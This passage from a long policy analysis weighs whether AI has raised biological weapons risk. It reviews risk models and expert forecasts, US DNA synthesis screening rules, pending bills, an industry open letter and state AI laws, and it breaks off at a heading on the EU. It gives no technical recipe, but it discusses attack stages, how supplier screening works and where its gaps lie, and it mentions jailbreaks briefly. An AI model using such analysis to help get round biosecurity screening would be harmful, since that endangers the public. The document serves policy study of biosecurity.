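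To support this judgement about novices, CBB cites the 2023 classroom exercise and RAND's planning trial, which are both too old to show much about current chatbots. For trained scientists, it relies on what specialised tools can do, such as predicting the effects of a genetic change. That evidence supports a real increase in ability, but it doesn't show that any hostile programme has used the tools.

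CBB also estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses, and that the number is growing. If so, the baseline risk may be rising even without AI. CBB has produced these assessments for years, and an earlier edition, *Det biologiske Trusselsbillede*, uses only open sources, according to its introduction. An outsider could therefore compare the editions to check whether the facts had changed or only the emphasis.

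Some outside experts share the Danish view of who benefits from AI. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is currently most concerned about states and organisations that already have scientists and laboratories, because AI amplifies their expertise. Her comments appear in Enikos' *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και τα βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek summary of a Guardian analysis. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have had a relatively limited net effect on the risk so far, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He expects this could change as models designed for biology improve.

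Other official statements are vaguer. The US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, warns of new biological threats from advances in fields like bioinformatics and genomic editing. Longterm Wiki presents this as part of a growing consensus about AI, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention AI. Norway's annual Focus assessment also covers the subject, and the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, summarises it under a heading about "expanding" risks. *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, from the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), expresses the most uncertainty.

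| Country | Wording | Present or future? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, in Sørensen's account | Risk depends "increasingly on intention rather than on technological and accessibility limitations" | A change already under way |
| United Kingdom, MI5 | AI has the "potential to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons" | Future |
| United States, 2024 | New technology "could enable development of novel biological threats" | A possibility, with no mention of AI |
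| Norway, in the Pandora Report's heading | "Expanding Biological Weapons Risks Amid AI Advances" | A present rise, though "amid" leaves the cause open |
| Germany, TAB | "not possible to reliably assess how this might change in the future" | No claim of change |

The British government also publishes a National Risk Register, and its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) says that biological risks "regularly top" the register. That ranking isn't evidence about AI. The strategy's example is the Covid-19 pandemic, and a risk that regularly ranks at the top hasn't necessarily grown.

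### Why neither silence nor more reports can settle the matter

McCallum's "not yet realised" would probably be true today even if AI had already raised the risk a good deal, because serious biological attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has doubled their frequency from one every 20 years to one every 10. If attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

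P(no attack) = e^(−λt)

At the old rate, the chance of five years without an attack is 78%. At the doubled rate it is still 61%, so five quiet years are only weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed. It would take about 30 quiet years to make the doubled rate look implausible, since a gap that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring at that rate.

A single attack wouldn't settle the question either. The chance of at least one attack in five years is 22% at the old rate and 39% at the new one. An attack alone should therefore make people only moderately more confident that the risk had risen, though most would feel certain of it. Evidence of how the attacker had used AI, and of whether the attack would have failed without it, would be much more informative.

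Reports of misuse are more frequent than attacks, but their number depends on how hard people look. According to Anthropic, the number of such cases AI companies had made public rose from zero to five in September 2026. The increase reflects a decision to publish. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The figure gives some idea of scale but can't show a trend until someone repeats the search.

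More organisations are now looking for AI-enabled threats. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", as McCallum put it (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). The centre will probably find things that MI5 would have missed a year ago. Growing attention also produces more news coverage. Enikos lists four events behind the growing fears of 2026: a warning from experts in April, an open letter in June, the announcement of AI-designed viruses in August and Anthropic's disclosure in September. None of the four was an attack, and the viruses dated from the year before.

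TAB calls for continuous monitoring, which could produce evidence of a real change if the method stayed the same. Anthropic could repeat its 30-day search every few months under fixed rules and publish how many accounts it examined and how many it flagged. Other developers would need to do the same, because users turned away by one company may move to another, which would lower the first company's count without reducing the number of attempts.

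## What forecasts and risk models show

There have been too few attacks to calculate a rate, so analysts who want a yearly probability either split an attack into stages, estimate the probability of each stage and multiply them, or ask experts and practised forecasters for a figure. Both methods can produce a precise number, such as 0.15% a year, but it summarises judgements rather than recorded events.

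### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the first approach. He works at GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation, and he models one kind of attack. In it, one to five people with no state or organisation directing them make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI systems. The formula is:

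deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as synthesis screening and the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%.
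- D is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million on average.

He estimates the first four separately for three groups. The last column below multiplies his central values together, including the 20% for E.

| Group | People (A) | Able in the laboratory (L) | Get past other obstacles (O) | Would try each year (R) | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.12% |
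| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 per million | 0.03% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 per million | 0.01% |

Take the science graduates. Of 20 million people, 1% could do the laboratory work, which leaves 200,000. About 26% of those would get past the other obstacles, which leaves 52,000. If 0.03 in every million try each year, the chance of an attack is about 0.16% a year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.03%. (Some of Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught, but his sums treat it as the share who get through. He also gives it as 33% in one place, which barely affects the total.)

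The three rows add up to 0.16%. His own figure is 0.15%, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values. The median result was about 2,000 deaths a year. That is less than 0.15% of 2.5 million, because a few enormous epidemics raise the average number of deaths but barely change the median.

In this baseline, people with biology doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the total and account for about three-quarters of the risk.

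The evidence behind the inputs is very uneven. Official statistics give the number of graduates, and the history of natural epidemics is a guide to deaths. For O, Righetti had to use comparisons as loose as high-value heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded, and plots to kill American presidents, where 2 of 32 injured the target. He then raised the estimate, since anyone who managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average plotter. His figure for E relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds the details because they are sensitive.

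### If AI crossed two thresholds

Righetti then supposes that future AI systems cross two capability thresholds. The first is crossed if a randomised trial shows that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. The second is crossed if graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only internet access scored about 3.5 in RAND's planning trial.

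If AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework.

The 1.0% figure assumes that a trial has found an effect that the largest laboratory trial so far did not find, so it is not an estimate of the present risk. The laboratory trial did, however, use different tasks and mid-2025 models. The 0.15% figure is also an estimate, not a measurement. Because it describes the risk "today", it may include some help from the AI of 2025, so it is not quite the same as baseline risk.

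The overlap between the two ranges doesn't put the rise in doubt, because the two figures share most of their uncertain inputs. If one is too high, the other probably is too.

A more serious weakness is that much of the rise comes from assumptions that neither threshold would test. With the central values, raising only the science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% takes the total from 0.16% to about 0.47%, which is about a third of the full increase. The rest arises because Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates, raise that of the third group tenfold, and double the share of people in the two less trained groups who would try. These are reasonable guesses, but a trial that found the 10-point gain would not confirm them. The second threshold, on attack plans, changes no number in the estimate, because he assumes that the lower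 average ability of the larger group who now get that far would cancel out the better planning.

In another scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly more, to 1.3%, but deaths reach 52,000 a year because he assumes the epidemics would be worse.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI crossed the two thresholds, and their estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so the agreement is weak evidence that he is right. The reviewers also disagreed a lot with each other, and for several inputs some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

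The hardest input to estimate is R, the share of people who would try. One comparison, based on past cases of terrorists who might have wanted such a weapon, suggests about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. Another, based on attempts to assassinate presidents, suggests about 0.1. Forecasters in a related survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03, and the public record is a weak check on that figure because it omits unreported plots. For one toxin, the record shows about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

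If R were ten times higher in every group, the baseline risk would rise to about 1.5% and the risk in the AI scenario to about 10%, which would still be about seven times the baseline. Disagreements about R are therefore mostly about the overall size of the risk. The relative increase from AI depends more on L, the laboratory success rate.

Experts disagree strongly about L too. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that most novices could succeed with online resources, while others thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality. Righetti estimates that about two-thirds of the people who put in a month's work would give up before the end of the third month, so AI would have to help novices quickly to make much difference. Trials can narrow the disagreement about L but not about R, since nobody can run a trial of who would want to start an epidemic.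 Intelligence agencies may have better information about R than the public does.

AI could also change R. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the fear that many people might want to kill millions and that, given an easy way, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The model reflects this fear by assuming that R rises with L. That assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase in the AI scenario, but the evidence for it is thin. Publicity about biological danger might also raise R by drawing attackers' attention to biological weapons, but Righetti cites research which found that Covid-19 didn't seem to make these weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Lone attackers may behave differently.

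### Asking experts directly

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

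The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The 0.3% baseline is twice Righetti's, but the two figures measure different events. The institute's threshold for deaths is ten times as high, which lowers the probability, but it also counts epidemics that weren't caused by a lone attacker, which raises it.

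If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prevented anyone from downloading the most advanced ones. The lower estimate also assumed that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase, though nobody had tried them on that scale.

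Most participants badly misjudged the timing, predicting that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. In tests with SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The participants had also underestimated existing models. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the *median* expert virologist came out in February 2024.

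The experts' estimate is not necessarily 1.5% now that a model has met the condition. When they gave that figure, most of them thought the achievement was at least five years away, and they may have pictured AI that was much more capable in other ways. That a model reached the score so early was a reason to worry more about AI, but also to doubt that the score meant as much as they had assumed.

### The Lugar survey, twenty years on

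Experts were forecasting biological attacks long before chatbots existed. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) surveyed 85 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, when he chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Their median estimate of the probability of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" was 10% over the next five years and 20% over the next ten. The means were 19.7% and 32.6%.

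The survey became known for a different number, a 50% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction within five years. Lugar never asked his experts for that probability. He asked separately about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and then wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He warned that the four risks are not independent, so nobody could simply compound them mathematically. But compounding the five-year medians as if they *were* independent gives almost exactly his figure:

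1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

The ten-year medians imply a combined risk of 67%. That figure would be lower if the same groups or conditions would lead to several kinds of attack, which seems likely.

Later accounts soon dropped this qualification. CBS News reported that the experts had "concluded" the chance was 50%. A 2005 master's thesis, included in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory review (2024) of publications that cite the survey, repeats the figure as the probability of an attack. Righetti does much the same in his own account of earlier forecasts. The figure spread awareness of the risk, but readers learned less from it about what the experts believed than they thought.

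In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk observed that the world had so far avoided the worst, and that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. No major biological attack occurred in 2010 or the five years after. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019.

Ten years without an attack don't show that the median forecast of 20% was wrong, since that forecast gave an 80% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had said 1% would have given a 99% chance of no attack, so the ten years favour the sceptic only slightly. They are much stronger evidence against the four respondents who had put the chance of an attack at 97% or more, by at least 33 to 1 compared with the sceptic. Another sign that the answers were rough is that the median forecast for a major chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, as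 if the second five years carried no risk.

Researchers also cannot use the survey to measure how the risk has changed since. Its 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% a year, seven times the 0.3% that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute for 2028, but the institute asked about 100,000 deaths, whereas the survey's "numerous fatalities" might mean a few dozen.

### A forecast that fell while the models improved

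The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update shows how a forecast can change without any change in the risk. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. It also asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

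By then o3 had already matched the top virologists. If the respondents had applied the conditional forecast from the 2025 study, their median would have been nearer 1.5%. This isn't a clean test, because the two panels may have differed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a conditional forecast reliably predicts what experts will think later.

The respondents then learned that novices with AI had done no better than novices without it. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months after the first, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The spread of answers also narrowed, though this is weak evidence of greater accuracy because the respondents had seen one another's forecasts.

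The trial's results changed only awareness of the risk, since the mid-2025 models were as helpful to novices after the results as before. Meanwhile, developers were releasing better models, so the actual risk for 2028 may have been rising while the forecast fell. It is hard to say whether 0.2% is closer to the truth than 0.3%, because so few novices in the trial succeeded.

In the first study, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and in the second they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Only 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Both mistakes could come from the belief that a high score on the test requires practical mastery. People who believe this will expect the score to come late, and will expect a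 model that achieves it to be a very good teacher.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked respondents how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. But the median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

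## What the United States has done

Experts told the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 that safeguards could remove most of the extra risk from AI. They assumed these safeguards would include a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, which the United States still does not have. Instead, the White House has told scientists who receive federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Congress has considered several bills but passed none of them, and California and New York have placed duties on AI developers.

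### How a supplier screens an order

A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company. Before making the DNA, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who is ordering it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likens this screening to a security check.

The federal rules of 2024, summarised for suppliers in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), required the company to confirm every customer's identity. If the software found a "sequence of concern", the company also had to confirm that the customer had a legitimate use for it. A match is often innocent. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. Someone at the company therefore looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before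 deciding whether to make the DNA.

Suppliers report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records of what they sold. These records can help investigators trace material after an attack, which was very hard in the 2001 anthrax case.

Jason Gammack, who heads the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue.

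### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Nucleic acid screening in the United States predates chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as "a progression of reactive steps". In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010 and revised it on 13 October 2023.

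The notice announcing that revision (Federal Register, 2023) gives technical and commercial reasons for it. Laboratories could now convert RNA to DNA and back, so suppliers had to treat both with equal care. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, were also becoming common. These are claims about real changes, which would affect the baseline risk even without language models.

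President Biden signed his executive order on AI 17 days later. The order required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and funding agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. According to an official explanation of the order, quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, the aim was to "manage risks potentially made worse by AI". The word "potentially" leaves open whether AI had made any risks worse.

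OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and expected agencies to apply it to their grants within 180 days. However, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives the start date as 26 April 2025. Suppliers qualified by attesting that they complied, so laboratories had to rely on the supplier's word.

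President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order by April 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and the government's policy on dangerous pathogen research within 120 days.

OSTP missed both deadlines, the first by 15 months and the second by about ten. Meanwhile, laboratories had a framework that the government had promised to replace, and the official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that an update would follow. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had "nixed" the framework. That word describes the framework's practical state better than its legal one, since nothing had yet replaced it.

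Outside groups had offered fairly detailed advice soon after the order. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), a consortium of engineering biologists wanted grantees to buy only from suppliers whose screening had passed an independent test, starting on 1 January 2026. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the commercial incentive to screen. ARI wanted Congress to put the rules into law so that a new president couldn't simply drop them.

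### The July 2026 policy and work done only on computers

The delayed research policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, mainly covers dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, gave three principles for the policy, none of which depends on the use of AI in biology. The principles are that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical enterprise must monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting them.

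According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers AI when researchers plan to create or modify an agent that resulted from computer-based work and meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. It doesn't prohibit the computer work itself, including developing models that could design new agents, unless the project involves an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country.

Suppose a university group uses a design tool to propose changes to a virus. The group may run the tool and study the output, but if it then plans to make the virus, the policy applies. If the group's partner is an institute in a country of concern, the policy may prohibit even the computer work.

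The July policy applies only to laboratory work, which fits the National Academies' finding that an AI-designed agent becomes dangerous only when someone physically produces it. This also spares a great deal of useful research from restriction. But a federally funded scientist can lawfully publish a powerful design tool, and someone without federal funding, whom the policy was never meant to govern, can download it. Pannu had asked Congress for controls on the few riskiest tools for much the same reason, and the policy doesn't include them.

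### The screening policy of 5 November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening replaces the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from "Adherent Suppliers".

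To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code) through a verified screener, a system that checks sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and tests screeners against them. HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, keeps the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

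| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that screening works | The supplier vouches for itself | NIST verifies the screener |
| Benchtop machines | Rules cover the sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
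| Records | Suppliers keep them | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years |

Researchers as well as suppliers face penalties. A violation can end funding immediately and make the violator ineligible for more for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

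*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the policy as turning a voluntary norm into a requirement. This slightly overstates the change, because the 2024 framework already tied screening to federal grants. The real change is that someone other than the supplier now checks the screening. Drew Endy of Stanford praises this change in 王's article, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse of DNA harder.

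Esvelt also notes the policy's largest limitation, that it covers only federally funded researchers. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone. Terrorists, the people the policy is most meant to stop, are unlikely to have federal grants, so it will affect them only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. Many suppliers probably will, since running two systems would be a nuisance. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The government says it wants to encourage screening of all orders, though NTI found no mechanism in the policy for doing so.

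Another gap is that the policy's rules for benchtop synthesisers apply to new machines, while many older ones remain in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to. The Congressional Research Service also notes that responsibility for compliance lies with suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily with the AI developers who build design tools or language models.

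NIST has to carry out much of the policy, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy says NIST must do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, and a later administration could revise it.

Until suppliers change what they do, the policy can't have reduced the risk by much. Its effect will then depend on how many suppliers weren't screening properly before, and nobody has published a good figure for that. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, propose ways to measure progress. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They call the policy "a big step"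 but accept that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

Reports to the FBI will probably rise sharply once verified screeners start sending them, but mostly because of the new reporting rule.

NTI reports that the policy's preamble notes the unfairness to responsible firms of competing against firms without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service says the policy takes account of "impacts from the convergence of AI and biology". Neither of these official reasons amounts to a claim that AI has already made an attack more likely.

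### What became of the October 2026 standard

The 2024 framework contained a delayed change that has caused some confusion. At first, a sequence counted as "of concern" if its closest match was to an organism or toxin on a federal control list. From 13 October 2026, exactly three years after HHS revised its guidance, the definition was also to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if their source was not on a list. Suppliers were to start checking stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200 on the same date.

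Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, calls this a shift "from resemblance to function". The old test checks whether a sequence resembles a known threat, while the new one checks whether what it does is dangerous. The new test is harder to apply because, for many sequences, nobody knows the function well enough to say. On 2 October, 11 days before the deadline, Ram reported that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance for suppliers on applying the standard.

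The November policy replaced the framework 23 days after that date. The function-based standard had therefore formally come due, but it had almost no time to take hold. NIST is now responsible for deciding what counts as a sequence of concern, and will maintain both a list and an algorithm for doing so. How far American screening will consider function therefore depends on standards that NIST has not yet finished. The 2023 HHS guidance remains in place, and relevant parts of it will lapse only when the new policy is fully in force. It recommends but does not require that screening evolve towards function as knowledge improves.

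AI strengthens the case for this change because the 2025 protein-redesign study showed that software could alter a sequence until it no longer resembled the original. But HHS (2023) had set the goal two years earlier, and had also warned of sequences designed to evade the lists.

### Bills in the 119th Congress

Only a law can bind suppliers whose customers don't depend on federal money. The main bill is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on 29 January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's overlapping biosecurity powers. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says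 the bill would cover every company selling to American customers and subject them to audits and adversarial tests. According to the newspaper Mint, the bill exempts clearly harmless materials.

Four other bills deal with parts of the problem.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Make screening mandatory across the market | Lowers the risk, if screening works |
| H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Have NIST develop technical standards for screening | Makes screening more reliable |
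| S. 3952 | Have NIST write standards and evaluation tools for AI, and guard against unintended use of AI for biological and other weapons | Mostly better knowledge of what models can do |
| S. 4363 | Have the next federal biodefence threat assessment examine engineering biology | Better knowledge of the risk |
| S. 4069 | Have NIST set standards that make certain biological datasets ready for AI models | Helps research, and may make models more capable |

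S. 4069 could conflict with Pannu's request for controls on sensitive pathogen data, depending on which datasets NIST chooses to prepare under the bill. The two are compatible if those datasets are harmless.

None of the five bills had become law by mid-November 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service already describes further safeguards as a matter for the next Congress to consider. NTI wants the new Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197. The House bill is probably the narrower measure that ChinaTalk attributes to Representatives August Pfluger (R-Texas) and Chrissy Houlahan (D-Pennsylvania). NTI's merged version would also ensure that foreign customers' orders are screened and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

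In the statement quoted in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Cotton says his bill will make suppliers screen for "bad actors or dangerous pathogens" and will secure American leadership. His case for the bill uses no evidence about AI. S. 3952, by contrast, is explicitly about AI, but a duty to guard against misuse presupposes only that misuse could happen. S. 4363 comes closest to addressing whether the risk has changed, though the new assessment could help answer that only if it used the same method as the previous one.

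In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the political momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. She also lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, and agreement that a measure is sensible has not been enough to get it a vote.

### The open letter of June 2026

The most prominent appeal for a law is a letter organised by two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress. It came out late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The letter asks Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate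 David Baker.

The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes their claim about AI, which is that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". They don't claim that the barriers have fallen, or give a date by which they will.

Mint's report on the letter opens by saying that the executives cited evidence that AI systems "are eroding" the barriers. The change to the present tense made a possible future increase in risk sound current, so anyone who read only the newspaper would have come away more worried than the letter justified.

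The rest of the argument hardly depends on AI. The signatories also wrote that people had recognised DNA orders as a weak point since scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA, more than two decades earlier. That reason for requiring screening applied as much in 2010 as in 2026. If AI does erode the knowledge barriers, screening becomes more urgent, because a supplier's refusal would be one of the few obstacles left.

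Many of the signatories have something to gain. As ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and only lightly on AI developers. The heads of AI companies were therefore asking Congress to regulate companies other than their own. Admitting that AI might help attackers is uncomfortable for them, but it also advertises how capable their products are.

The DNA makers who signed, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa, would have to bear the costs, but they already screen, and a law would impose the same costs on rivals that don't. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents their support as crucial. That support is good evidence that screening is practicable, but weaker evidence that the rules they prefer are the best ones. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage,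 among the dangers. The companies' interests don't undermine the central proposal, since people who disagree about chatbots, such as Alstott and Murdick, had backed screening three years earlier.

### State laws on AI developers

The federal measures leave AI companies to decide how to test their models for biological danger. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public agency. No federal law requires this, but two states require part of it.

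California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as one way a model could contribute to such an incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

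New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans, but New York's gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

California's legislators also cited what might happen, writing into the statute their concern that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities, including for biological attacks, unless developers take care. The law's 50-person threshold defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic and doesn't estimate how likely such a harm is.

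SB 53's computing threshold excludes most biological design tools because they generally need far less computing to train than the largest language models. Sandbrink expected these tools to increase the maximum possible harm.

California has also considered regulating DNA itself through AB 1864, a bill that would require screening within the state. Gammack credits the state for the bill but fears that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Disclosure requirements are less prone to this problem, because federal officials can also read a safety framework published for California regulators. These requirements directly increase awareness, but they reduce the risk only if a company behaves more carefully because outsiders are watching, or if an official who reads the reports has the power to act on them.

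## What other governments and international bodies have done

The European Union already puts wider duties on AI developers than California or New York does, and it is considering a law on screening DNA orders of the kind that Congress hasn't passed. Britain relies on guidance and agreements with companies. China controls biological research tightly but, like the United States, doesn't require every supplier to screen DNA orders.

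### The EU's AI Act

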